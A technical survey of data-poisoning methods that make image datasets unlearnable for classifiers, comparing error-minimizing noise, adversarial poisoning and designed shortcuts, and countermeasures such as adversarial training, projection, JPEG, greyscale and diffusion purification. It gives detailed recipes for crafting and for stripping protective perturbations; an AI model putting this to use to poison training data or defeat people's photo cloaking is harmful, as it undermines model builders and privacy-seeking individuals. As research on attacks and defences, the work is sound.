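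The 250-step poison lowers accuracy from the 94.56% that Fowl and colleagues got with clean data to 8.15% at the end of training, a drop of about 86 points. At epoch 8, when the poison is weakest, accuracy is 57.30%, which is still 37 points below the clean result. The claim that the poison is seven times less effective at epoch 8 comes from dividing 57.30 by 8.15, which makes the difference sound larger than it is.

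The three PGD rows also don't isolate the effect of the number of steps, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made the 10-step and 100-step poisons with a ResNet-50 and the 250-step one with a ResNet-18. Their poisons made with a momentum version of the attack allow a fairer comparison, because they all used a ResNet-18. As the number of steps rose from 10 to 100 to 250, final accuracy fell from 25.27% to 14.58% to 12.36%, but peak accuracy stayed at about 70%. The extra steps lowered final accuracy but didn't prevent the network from learning useful features at the start of training.

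Whether peak or final accuracy matters more depends on whether the trainer has clean images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue that early stopping works even for a trainer who suspects nothing, because trainers normally choose the best version of a network. This is true only if the held-back images are clean. If the trainer holds back part of the perturbed data, the shortcut predicts the labels there too, so accuracy keeps rising and the trainer has no reason to stop. But the trainer doesn't need many clean images to find the peak. An accuracy estimate from 100 of them is typically off by about five points, which is close enough to tell a network with 57% accuracy from one with 8%.

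In 2023, Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with five architectures and gave the trainer more freedom. They tried four initial learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, and recorded the highest accuracy that the network reached at any point with any of them. The final accuracy is for the usual rate of 0.1. For a ResNet-18, the results were:

| Perturbation of CIFAR-10 | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
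|---|---|---|
| Loss-raising | 62.03% | 7.19% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 40.80% | 10.09% |
| Random noise in four patches | 32.06% | 13.90% |
| Random noise, class-wise | 79.30% | 11.02% |

The first three rows rank in the reverse order when sorted by final accuracy instead of peak accuracy. Sample-wise error-minimizing noise had a lower peak than loss-raising noise on all five architectures. Patch noise had the lowest peak on all five, with four patches on four of them and 16 on the fifth. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on the ResNet-18 or on a particular learning rate.

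### Why quickly learned noise has a low peak

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for a predictor of the peak. For each poison, they noted the first epoch in which the training loss fell below 0.5, an arbitrary threshold that nearly 85% of the poisons passed by epoch 10. Poisons that the network learned sooner had lower peaks.

A plausible reason, which also applies to the one-pixel method, is that once the network has found the shortcut, little gradient remains to improve its use of the photograph. The network reaches this point early if it can learn the noise within an epoch or two. Loss-raising noise takes longer to learn, so the network picks up more of the useful features before it starts to rely on the noise.

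Zhu and colleagues' training curves fit this account. Training accuracy on error-minimizing data rose quickly to 100%, while test accuracy either barely rose or rose slightly and then fell. A learning rate of 0.0001 was too low for a network to learn clean CIFAR-10 properly, but at that rate the network still fitted the perturbed images perfectly, and its peak test accuracy was much higher than at 0.01. They concluded that networks learn something useful from perturbed data but quickly forget it.

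Part of the correlation probably exists because weak poisons make networks learn slowly, rather than the reverse. Several of the 25 poisons barely worked, and a network trained on a weak poison can lower its loss only by learning from the photographs, which takes longer. Fast learning is still a useful design target, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used it to design the patch noise.

#### Random noise in patches

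To make this noise, the program divides the image into square patches. For each patch, it randomly shifts each of the three colour channels up or down by the full 8/255. Every image in a class gets the same pattern. With four patches on a CIFAR-10 image, each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, and there are $2^{12}=4096$ possible patterns for the ten classes.

The number of patches matters a great deal:

| Patches | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
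|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.83% | 74.79% |
| 2 | 34.96% | 31.14% |
| 4 | 24.51% | 11.45% |
| 16 | 24.54% | 20.32% |
| 64 | 33.21% | 13.00% |
| 1,024 (one per pixel) | 66.58% | 11.64% |

Noise with one patch does little harm, partly because three channels with two options each give only eight patterns, so at least two of the ten classes must share one. Noise with a separate value for every pixel (1,024 patches) gives each class a distinctive pattern, but the network takes longer to find it and learns a lot from the photographs first. Final accuracy is almost the same for 4 and 1,024 patches, but peak accuracy differs by 42 points.

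Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tried smooth random patterns made from a few low frequencies, because networks tend to learn such patterns early. These did worse, with peaks between 43% and 76%. The drawback of patch noise is that people can sometimes see it, even within the 8/255 budget, because a flat block of shifted colour is easier to notice than the same change scattered over single pixels.

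### Why better attacks did not make better poisons

Fowl and colleagues made loss-raising noise work by using more PGD steps, so one might expect stronger adversarial attacks in general to make stronger poisons. An attack is usually considered stronger if it transfers, meaning that its images also fool networks that the attacker didn't use to make them. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained four networks of different architectures on clean CIFAR-10, measured how many of the perturbed training images each one misclassified, and compared the average with the damage that the same images did as training data.

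| Attack | Images misclassified, average of four networks | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 80.26% | 45.02% | 11.59% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 91.70% | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| Momentum attack, 100 steps | 41.46% | 69.05% | 14.58% |
| Recolouring, warping and PGD combined | 91.13% | 80.31% | 80.00% |

The combined attack shifts the colours of an image with one function, moves its pixels slightly and then adds ordinary PGD noise. It fools trained networks about as often as 250-step PGD, yet a network trained on its images reaches 80% accuracy. The momentum attack fools trained networks less than half as often, but a network trained on its images reaches only 14.58% accuracy.

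An attack on a trained network can change each image in whatever way works. A poison's changes must also be consistent within each class and easier for a new network to learn than the content of the photograph. Recolouring and warping probably don't meet the second requirement, because they resemble the random colour changes and distortions that trainers often add to training images, which networks learn to ignore.

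Later work suggests that features shared by several networks do strengthen a poison, as long as it is otherwise well made. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 30 PGD steps to push each image towards the class three places later in the list, much as Fowl and colleagues had done. A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 28.59% accuracy. Averaging the gradients of five crafting models, which shared an architecture but had trained for different lengths of time, lowered this to 12.77%. The researchers explain that averaging keeps only the directions that work for all five models.

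### Head-to-head results across six papers

At least six papers have tested both kinds of noise on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and ordinary training. The table gives final accuracy on clean test images, so lower accuracy means a stronger poison.

| Paper | Error-minimizing noise | Adversarial poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues, 2021 | 19.85% | 6.25% |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2022 | 32.83% | 8.15% |
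| Zhu and colleagues, 2023 | 10.09% | 7.19% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | 24.17% | 11.21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 20.61% | 9.10% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 18.26% | 31.41% |

Adversarial poisoning does more damage in five of the six, by 3 to 25 points. The same method can also give very different results in different papers. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the code that Huang and colleagues had released, but their network's final accuracy was 13 points higher than in the original paper. The difference in initial learning rate, 0.025 in one case and 0.1 in the other, may partly explain this.

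Wang and colleagues' result is the exception, and it isn't just a bad run, because it is an average of three. The runs varied by about 5 points for adversarial poisoning and 1 point for error-minimizing noise. The order was the same on a VGG-19, with 26.89% for adversarial poisoning and 19.61% for error-minimizing noise. Their 31.41% is close to the 28.59% they got from their own 30-step noise, so a relatively weak version of the attack could explain the result. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two papers doesn't show that one method is better. Only comparisons within a paper are informative, and even those depend on how carefully the researchers reproduced the older method.

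Designed shortcuts also often look stronger in the papers that introduced them than in later tests. A ResNet-18 trained on one-pixel data reached 15.56% test accuracy in the original paper, but 25.32% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 32.88% in Zhang and colleagues'. Accuracy rose from 18.48% to 25.48% for the class-dependent blur, and from 13.54% to 22.73% for synthetic separable noise. The results for autoregressive noise changed less, with 11.75% in the original paper, 11.68% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 17.41% in Zhu and colleagues' 2026 tests.

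In those 2026 tests, a ResNet-18 trained on clean data for 200 epochs reached 94.45% accuracy. The strongest poison, Zhu and colleagues' own MI-UE, lowered this to 9.95%, and it was also the strongest on all eight architectures they compared. At half the usual budget, 4/255, MI-UE lowered accuracy to 10.49%, compared with 23.79% for the class-targeted poisons that Fowl and colleagues made at that budget. Independent tests may well find higher accuracy, as they did for several older methods. For someone protecting photographs, the difference between 6% and 11% matters little, since random guessing gets 10%.

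### Other architectures

Judged by final accuracy, adversarial poisoning is still stronger on most deep convolutional networks. In Zhu and colleagues' 2026 tests, it reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a wide ResNet to between 11% and 12%, while error-minimizing noise reduced it to between 23% and 25%. Zhang and colleagues also found adversarial poisoning stronger on a DenseNet-121, with an accuracy of 9.86% against 18.29%. Zhu and colleagues' 2023 tests gave the opposite result for that network, with 39.77% for loss-raising noise and 10.05% for error-minimizing noise.

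The order reverses on small networks, where error-minimizing noise lowered accuracy more than adversarial poisoning did. LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s, reached 31.38% accuracy with adversarial poisoning and 26.30% with error-minimizing noise. For a network with three fully connected layers, the figures were 61.03% and 28.54%. Adversarial poisoning had almost no effect on that network, which reached only 62.12% on clean data.

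Vision transformers divide an image into small squares and learn how the squares relate to one another. They give the least consistent results:

| Test | Clean data | Error-minimizing noise | Adversarial poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2023 | – | 10.35% | 64.15% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 (ViT-B) | 90.92% | 27.35% | 24.21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 (ViT-Tiny) | 77.57% | 25.37% | 35.13% |

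Error-minimizing noise does more damage in two of the three tests and slightly less in the third. Zhang and colleagues call adversarial poisoning intrinsically ineffective against vision transformers, which goes too far given the 24.21% figure. It is probably weaker against them because the poisoner usually crafts the noise with a ResNet-18, and a transformer probably shares fewer faint features with a ResNet than another convolutional network does.

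The ranking by peak accuracy is more consistent across architectures. In the 2023 tests, the vision transformer's peak accuracy was 64.21% with loss-raising noise, 56.64% with error-minimizing noise and 30.13% with four-patch noise, the same order as on the ResNet-18.

### Other datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on CIFAR-100 and on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using a fifth of the ImageNet images. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 reached 9.07% accuracy with error-minimizing noise and 7.05% with adversarial poisoning. On ImageNet, the figures were 17.70% and 6.38%. Adversarial poisoning was also no longer weaker against the vision transformer. The two methods were almost equal on CIFAR-100, and adversarial poisoning was slightly stronger on ImageNet.

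Results for error-minimizing noise on ImageNet vary too much between papers to settle which kind is stronger. Wang and colleagues measured 2.80% on the first 100 classes, and Zhu and colleagues measured 1.26% in 2026. Results differ most for class-wise noise, for which Huang and colleagues reported 2.70% and Zhang and colleagues reported 47.26%. Huang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255 on ImageNet, which may account for some of the difference.

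Fowl and colleagues also compared the two kinds on face recognition, protecting 50 people in a dataset of more than 10,000. Accuracy on those people was 8% with their noise and 16% with Huang and colleagues' error-minimizing noise. But Fowl and colleagues made their noise with a model already trained on this face dataset, while Huang and colleagues made theirs using photographs of 100 people from a different dataset. A private individual is more likely to be in Huang and colleagues' position.

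There is less evidence about peak accuracy outside CIFAR-10. In Zhu and colleagues' 2023 tests on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 peaked at 34.66% accuracy with sample-wise error-minimizing noise and 13.17% with four-patch noise. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the peaks were 28.18% and 10.80%. Error-minimizing noise gave the lower final accuracy on both datasets, so early stopping matters there too. Zhu and colleagues didn't report results for loss-raising noise on either dataset, so the claim that it has a higher peak than error-minimizing noise is supported only by results on CIFAR-10.

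## Which kind survives a trainer who tries to remove it?

In most of those comparisons, the trainer did nothing to counter the perturbations, except perhaps stop training early. A trainer who suspects them can clean the images before training or change the training procedure. Wang and colleagues applied seven published countermeasures to CIFAR-10 poisons of both kinds. The table gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. Here, high accuracy means the trainer succeeded.

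| What the trainer does | Error-minimizing noise | Adversarial poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.26% | 31.41% |
| Adversarial training | 69.72% | 82.81% |
| Projects out the most predictive directions | 64.37% | 46.35% |
| Converts the images to greyscale | 89.09% | 20.99% |
| Compresses the images as JPEGs | 78.91% | 81.32% |
| Purifies the images with a diffusion model | 82.07% | 86.33% |
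| Trains on loss-raising augmentations | 82.08% | 66.46% |
| Applies random matrix transformations | 19.49% | 78.24% |

Neither kind survives a trainer who picks the right countermeasure. The best countermeasures bring accuracy to 89.09% for error-minimizing noise and 86.33% for adversarial poisoning, compared with about 94% for clean data. Greyscale almost completely undoes error-minimizing noise but doesn't help against adversarial poisoning, while random transformations do the reverse. A trainer with a small set of clean test images can try every countermeasure and keep the one that works best.

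### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the trainer perturbs the data at every step to raise the current model's loss, then trains the model on the perturbed data. Each perturbation must stay within a radius $\rho$.

Suppose the poisoner turned a clean photograph $x$ into $x'=x+\delta$, and no colour value moved by more than $\epsilon$. If $\rho$ is at least $\epsilon$, the changes open to the trainer include $-\delta$, which undoes the poison exactly. It follows that

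$$\max_{\|a\|_\infty\le\rho} L(F(x'+a),y)\ \ge\ L(F(x),y).$$

A network with a low worst-case loss on the perturbed image therefore has a low loss on the clean photograph too, even though the trainer never sees $\delta$. Tao and colleagues proved a version of this for whole data distributions in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. The inequality holds whether the poisoner raised or lowered the crafting model's loss, so it gives no reason to expect either kind of perturbation to survive better.

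Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a radius of 8/255 and three PGD steps. The table gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the results for their own method, orthogonal projection.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 7.96% | 85.32% | 14.74% |
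| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 25.75% | 86.18% | 87.99% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |
| One pixel per class | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |
| One pixel plus error-minimizing noise | 20.11% | 12.22% | 39.43% |

With either kind of perturbation in the training data, adversarial training reaches an accuracy within two points of what it achieves on clean data. But it lowers accuracy by about seven points even on clean images, because the network has to ignore faint features that help it classify photographs. Its three PGD steps also add three gradient computations to each training step, so training takes roughly four times as long.

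Adversarial training with a smaller radius lowers accuracy less and is often enough to counter the poison. Fu, He and colleagues (*Robust Unlearnable Examples*, 2022) and Zhu and colleagues (2026) both tried several radii on poisons with the usual budget of 8/255.

| Radius | Clean data (Fu) | Error-minimizing (Fu) | Adversarial poisoning (Fu) | Error-minimizing (Zhu) | Adversarial poisoning (Zhu) |
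|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 52.81% | 22.48% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 84.29% | 88.14% |

When the training radius is half the poisoner's budget, both kinds of perturbation lose most or all of their effect. The inequality doesn't cover this case, because it requires a radius of at least 8/255. The trainer probably doesn't have to undo the noise completely, only make it less useful than the animal's shape for predicting the label.

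The two papers differ on which kind fails first. Adversarial poisoning failed at 1/255 in Fu and colleagues' paper but still did great damage at 2/255 in Zhu and colleagues'. Fu and colleagues used a weaker version, which left 22.51% accuracy under ordinary training compared with 11.21% for Zhu and colleagues, so I would not generalize either result to all adversarial poisoning.

One-pixel shortcuts survive adversarial training because the change to the pixel can exceed the perturbation budget. The poisoner may turn a dark pixel bright yellow, and changes of up to 8/255 cannot turn it back, so the pixel still predicts the label. Adversarial training may even help the poisoner, since it discourages the network from using faint features but not from using a very strong one. Accuracy was 15.35% with ordinary training and 11.77% with adversarial training.

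Wang and colleagues got a higher figure, 40.28%, for the same poison. They got 49.32% for the class-dependent blur, which also changes colour values by far more than 8/255. Both poisons are designed shortcuts, but so is synthetic separable noise, which adversarial training easily defeats. Whether a poison survives adversarial training depends mainly on how much it changes the image.

### Orthogonal projection

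Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed their projection for shortcuts that a linear classifier can find. The trainer first fits a linear classifier to the perturbed images for 20 passes through the data. For CIFAR-10, its weights form a matrix $W$ with ten columns, one per class, each with one weight for each of the 3,072 colour values. A standard factorisation, $W=QR$, gives a matrix $Q$ whose ten columns are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same directions as the weights. The trainer then replaces each image, written as a list of 3,072 numbers, by

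$$x_r=x-QQ^{\top}x.$$

This subtracts the part of the image that lies along those ten directions and leaves the other 3,062 unchanged. The real network is then trained on the results. The only extra work is one linear fit and one matrix multiplication, so the method takes far less computation than adversarial training. It also removes any useful content in the ten directions. On clean data, accuracy fell by 4.21 points, and the drop could be larger for small images with many classes, because the method removes one direction per class.

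Class-wise noise is a nearly ideal target for this method because the pattern shared across a class is the easiest thing for the linear classifier to learn. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues displayed the learned weights as images, they looked almost the same as the added perturbations. The projection removes any pattern that lies within the span of those weights. After projection, training on images with class-wise error-minimizing noise gave 89.98% accuracy, almost the same as the 90.16% from projected clean data.

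The linear fits help explain why the projection fails against adversarial poisoning. A linear classifier can easily separate the noise by class on its own, but not when it is mixed with the photographs, and the trainer has only the mixture. The classifier therefore learns mostly from the photographs. Its weights don't resemble the noise, so projecting them out of the images removes very little of the poison.

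Sample-wise error-minimizing noise falls in between, at 65.17%. A linear classifier finds a rule that fits these images perfectly, but 50,000 different perturbations need not lie in ten directions. Enough predictive noise remains after the projection to keep the network well below 90%.

Wang and colleagues found much the same for sample-wise error-minimizing noise (64.37% accuracy). In their tests, projection also failed against adversarial poisoning, though less badly, raising accuracy from 31.41% to 46.35%. Results for autoregressive noise range from 13.03% in the original paper to 84.69% in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so it isn't clear whether that poison resists projection.

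### Compression and greyscale

A trainer can also remove the noise with ordinary image processing. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) reported in *Image Shortcut Squeezing* that simple compression works against all 12 poisons they tried, and argued that the field was wrong to believe no practical countermeasures existed.

They explain this by the frequency of the noise. Low-frequency noise changes slowly across the image, like a faint tint over one corner, while high-frequency noise changes from one pixel to the next. Networks tend to learn smooth patterns before fine detail, so a barely trained crafting model would produce low-frequency noise and a fully trained one would produce high-frequency noise. Converting the images to greyscale should remove the low-frequency noise, and JPEG compression should remove the high-frequency noise.

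JPEG compression damages high-frequency noise because it divides an image into blocks of eight by eight pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds off their strengths, most coarsely for the finest waves. Greyscale conversion removes colour and treats every pixel alike, regardless of the noise's frequency. The usual formula computes the grey value as $0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$, so noise that raises red and blue by 8 and lowers green by 8 changes the grey value by only 1.4. Greyscale should therefore work against smooth noise only to the extent that the noise changes colour rather than brightness.

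Error-minimizing noise comes from a barely trained crafting model and adversarial poisoning from a fully trained one, and greyscale gives 89.09% for the first and 20.99% for the second. That fits, but the two also differ in whether the poisoner lowered or raised the loss, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Other poisons can:

- HYPO lowers the loss of a fully trained crafting model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, JPEG compression worked against it and greyscale failed, as with adversarial poisoning.
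- GUE belongs to the loss-raising family, but its generator plays against a classifier that learns alongside it. Greyscale gave 89.52% in Wang and colleagues' tests, as with error-minimizing noise.

So the amount of training seems to matter more than the direction of the loss, at least for greyscale. The other half of the claim holds up less well, because strong JPEG compression evidently removes more than high frequencies. If it removed only fine noise, it should fail against error-minimizing noise, yet it reaches 78.91% accuracy. It gives between 78% and 82% for 11 of the 12 poisons that Wang and colleagues tested, and fails only against the class-dependent blur (43.31%).

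The contrast is sharper for COIN, the random transformation method in the first table. Accuracy with COIN was 78.24% for adversarial poisoning and 81.56% for class-wise random noise, but only 19.49% for error-minimizing noise and 24.68% for synthetic separable noise, which consists of blocks. COIN was designed for blurred images. If its matrices blend neighbouring pixels, as image resampling usually does, they would smear fine noise and leave smooth noise intact. Autoregressive noise doesn't fit this explanation, because it varies from pixel to pixel, yet COIN reached only 33.67%.

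The accuracy lost to JPEG compression depends on the quality setting. Zhu and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 78.52% at quality 6 and 88.17% at quality 30. When the training images contained error-minimizing noise, it reached 77.57% and 86.30% at the same settings. Gentler compression gave higher accuracy against nearly every poison in that test, so the common figure of about 80% partly reflects the damage from heavy compression rather than the strength of the poison.

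### Purification

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to turn noisy images into plausible clean ones by removing a little noise at a time. The trainer adds enough random noise to a perturbed image to mask the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to restore the picture. The result is close to the original photograph, and the perturbation is usually gone. The diffusion model must have learned from unperturbed images of a similar sort, but this requirement is not hard to meet for everyday photographs.

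Of the seven countermeasures Wang and colleagues tried, a purification method called ECLIPSE was the best against adversarial poisoning. Against error-minimizing noise it came third, well behind greyscale and slightly behind loss-raising augmentations. It works for a similar reason to adversarial training, as random noise can drown out small changes even when nobody knows what they were. Large changes are harder to remove this way, and ECLIPSE recovered 61.47% accuracy on one-pixel data and 34.18% on the class-dependent blur.

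Zhu and colleagues tried another diffusion purifier, AVA, and got accuracies between 85.13% and 88.72% on the eight poisons they listed, including 86.62% for error-minimizing noise. Purified clean data gave 89.15%, five points below ordinary training. They also tested D-VAE, which passes images through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds it. D-VAE lowered accuracy on clean data by only about a point and reached 91.42% on error-minimizing noise. These tests did not include adversarial poisoning, so the 86.33% from ECLIPSE is the main evidence for that kind.

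### Augmentations that raise the loss

UEraser, a 2023 method, adapts adversarial training by removing its limit on the size of the perturbation. It makes several heavily distorted copies of each training image, for example by shuffling the colour channels or overlaying cloud-like patterns, and trains the network only on the copy with the highest loss. A network that relies on a shortcut has a low loss when the shortcut is intact, so the copy with the highest loss is probably one in which the distortion broke the shortcut. The network then has to learn from the content of the picture.

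Most published results for the method are good. Zhu and colleagues measured 91.41% accuracy on error-minimizing noise and 93.32% on autoregressive noise, compared with 93.28% on clean data. Results for adversarial poisoning differ between studies. Wang and colleagues measured 66.46%, while Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) measured 88.39% in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*. The method also needs much more training. Dang and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 needs 200 epochs with it instead of 30.

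Dang and colleagues' framework, GAA, appeared in October 2026 and tries to replace UEraser's three hand-picked distortions with a search. It has three stages:

1. The trainer fits a stand-in network to the perturbed data until its loss is close to zero, so that it relies on the shortcut.
2. Gradient ascent adjusts a mixture of up to 18 operations, such as shearing, inverting bright colours and blurring, to raise this frozen network's loss. Two penalties keep the result close to the original picture.
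3. The real network trains on images distorted by the learned mixture. For the first 50 epochs it uses only the worst of several candidates for each image, as in UEraser.

On error-minimizing noise, GAA reached 80.0% and a random choice from the same operations reached 77.29%, so the search helps a little. UEraser reached 83.88% under the same schedule. It also outperformed GAA on the other five poisons, by 8 to 67 points. The largest gap was on autoregressive noise, where GAA reached 22.10% with a mixture it had learned on error-minimizing noise. When GAA learned a separate mixture for the kernel method's poison, it improved from 54.95% to 85.88%, still below UEraser's 90.21%.

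GAA's results for adversarial poisoning match its results for error-minimizing noise to two decimal places, and the same is true of random choice. That looks like a copying error, and I'd ignore those two numbers. The comparison still suggests that a trainer who fits a countermeasure closely to one shortcut can do worse on another than a trainer who distorts everything crudely.

### The poisoners' replies

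#### Noise that anticipates adversarial training

Fu and colleagues looked at why adversarial training undoes error-minimizing noise. The noise makes the loss small at one point, the perturbed image, but not in the neighbourhood around it, and the trainer's PGD steps quickly find a nearby image with a high loss. As the radius grew, the training loss on perturbed data came to match the loss on clean data. Their remedy was to lower the loss that remains after the trainer's attack:

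$$\min_\theta\sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_t\ \max_{\|a_i\|\le\rho} L\big(F(t(x_i+\delta_i)+a_i;\theta),y_i\big).$$

Here $t$ is a random crop or flip, and $a_i$ is the change that the poisoner expects the trainer to make. For each update of the noise, the program applies a few random transformations, runs PGD on each to raise the loss, and then moves $\delta_i$ in the direction that lowers the average of the resulting losses. Without the random transformations, a network adversarially trained at 4/255 reached 89.41% accuracy, as if the data were clean.

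The inequality from adversarial training also limits this method. If the trainer's radius $\rho$ is at least the poisoner's budget $\epsilon$, the trainer can always undo the noise, so the inner loss can't fall below the loss on the clean photograph. The poisoner therefore has to prepare for a trainer with $\rho < \epsilon$, but the trainer chooses $\rho$ afterwards.

Fu and colleagues designed error-minimizing noise with a budget of 8/255 to withstand adversarial training at a radius of 4/255. With this noise, a ResNet-18 adversarially trained at that radius reached 48.16% test accuracy, compared with 88.62% with plain error-minimizing noise. The new noise was weaker against ordinary training, where accuracy was 27.09% instead of 13.20%. It also had little effect on an adversarially trained DenseNet-121, which reached 81.48%, compared with 83.27% on clean data. When Zhu and colleagues tested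 the same kind of noise at a radius of 8/255, accuracy was 85.99%, slightly above the 85.10% for clean data.

#### Entangled features and mutual information

Another approach, entangled-feature noise (ENTF), makes classes overlap by moving images of different classes towards one another in a network's feature space, so that even the robust features become ambiguous. *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) criticises both approaches. It argues that the crafting model in Fu and colleagues' method isn't robust, and that noise which constrains only features does little to protect data in classification. It proposes adversarially training the crafting model from the start. Fowl and colleagues had found that adversarially trained crafting models make weak poisons against ordinary training, so the choice of crafting model may depend on which kind of training the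 poisoner expects.

The table gives Zhu and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at different radii. MI-UE is their own method, which packs the features of each class together.

| Training data | Ordinary training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 22.94% | 30.64% | 39.45% | 81.91% | 85.99% |
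| Entangled features | 91.96% | 81.38% | 77.95% | 76.84% | 75.72% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

Entangled features have almost no effect on ordinary training and lower accuracy by about ten points under adversarial training at the larger radii. MI-UE is stronger at every radius but loses most of its effect at 8/255, and the trainer can also defeat it with methods that need less computation. It held up very well against orthogonal projection (19.29% accuracy) and partly against UEraser (67.14%), but accuracy reached 81.35% with JPEG compression, 84.86% with D-VAE and 86.18% with AVA. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MI-UE does poorly against the best countermeasures, and note that these also lower accuracy on clean data.

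#### Two shortcuts at once

DUNE, a May 2026 method from Wang and colleagues, is based on the observation that each countermeasure misses some perturbations. It gives every image two perturbations. One is their fine class-targeted noise, within 8/255. The other shifts the red, green and blue channels of the whole image by fixed amounts that depend only on the class. Particle swarm optimisation, a gradient-free search, picks the shifts by trying many candidates on 1,000 images per class. Both perturbations use five crafting models.

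Their tests of the separate parts show why the pair works. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first two columns use a single crafting model, and the last uses all five.

| What the trainer does | Fine noise only | Colour shift only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.59% | 32.41% | 12.54% |
| Adversarial training | 78.91% | 42.47% | 24.41% |
| Greyscale | 18.68% | 70.93% | 11.85% |
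| JPEG compression | 80.66% | 47.25% | 31.18% |
| Random transformations (COIN) | 78.43% | 25.29% | 18.37% |

When the trainer removes one shortcut, the network uses the other. Fine noise survives greyscale, and the colour shift survives everything else in the table reasonably well. Part of the gain under adversarial training may come from the size of the colour shift. The search limits the shift by three measures of visual similarity instead of the 8/255 limit, so it may be too large for the trainer's PGD steps to undo.

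In the main tests, models trained on images poisoned with DUNE averaged 23.29% accuracy over the seven countermeasures and the undefended case. The next lowest average among the 12 earlier poisons was 39.58%, for the class-dependent blur. The most effective countermeasure against DUNE was ECLIPSE, which gave 57.49%. Wang and colleagues also tested trainers who know how DUNE works. Adding random colour shifts and random noise left accuracy below 30%. Normalising each channel of each image to cancel the colour shift, then compressing the result as a JPEG, gave 67.97%. The same combination gave about 80% for the older poisons, so DUNE still has an advantage, but two standard preprocessing steps are enough for the trainer's model to classify two thirds of the images correctly.

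### Detecting a perturbed dataset

A trainer who knows that a dataset is unlearnable can leave it out or try countermeasures. One test, from the 2023 paper *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, is to train a very simple network on the data and see how well it fits. A linear classifier perfectly fits data poisoned with error-minimizing noise, synthetic separable noise or one-pixel shortcuts, which reveals the poisoning. Adversarial poisoning is much harder to detect this way because a linear classifier fits its images only a little better than clean ones, and the test can't distinguish autoregressive noise from clean data at all. A suspiciously low training loss is another sign, which UEraser and image squeezing both exploit, according to Dang and colleagues.

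Poisons that come from a public tool are easier to detect, whatever kind they are. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, studied Fawkes and LowKey, two free programs that people can use to perturb photographs of their faces before posting them. Both programs use adversarial examples against known face-recognition models, much like adversarial poisoning. They trained an ordinary image classifier to tell perturbed photographs of 25 people from the originals. On photographs of 20 other people, its precision and recall were both 99.8%. The researchers add that detection could harm people, for instance if the police took an interest in those who perturb their pictures.

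### Released pictures and later trainers

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make an argument that applies to every poison in this section. The poisoner can't revise a released photograph, so the trainer needs only one method that works on the old pictures. They describe a game in rounds, where the poisoner may improve the perturbations each round but the trainer keeps everything from earlier rounds. If a new training method defeats the poison of round three, the trainer can use the pictures from rounds one to three and ignore the rest. There is no arms race, because improved poison doesn't protect pictures that are already out.

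The argument was tested on FaceScrub, a set of about 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each run, one person perturbed all their online pictures, and the trainer used a pretrained network to match new, unperturbed photographs to the nearest picture in the collection. Without any countermeasure, the error rate was 55% to 77% for people who had perturbed their pictures and 8% for others.

A trainer who has access to the programs that make the perturbations can perturb a public set of faces and teach the network to treat both versions of each face alike. In experiments, this brought the error rate for protected people down to the average. It is much easier than adversarial training because the perturbations are fixed, so the network doesn't have to withstand an opponent who adapts to it.

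The other trainer knows nothing about the programs and waits for better models. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, affected only the network it targeted. A version from April 2021 caused a 100% error rate on its new target and worked on several older networks, but failed against MagFace, a face-recognition model from March 2021. LowKey worked on all the dedicated face-recognition models but failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that the researchers had adapted to faces. Updating didn't help people who had used the first version. When half of a person's pictures carried the old perturbation and half the new one, the error rate was 6%, even on the new version's target.

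A trainer might hesitate to switch to a robust model if it is slightly less accurate for people who did not perturb their data. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues kept the higher accuracy by running the most accurate model first and using the robust one only when the first model's confidence was low.

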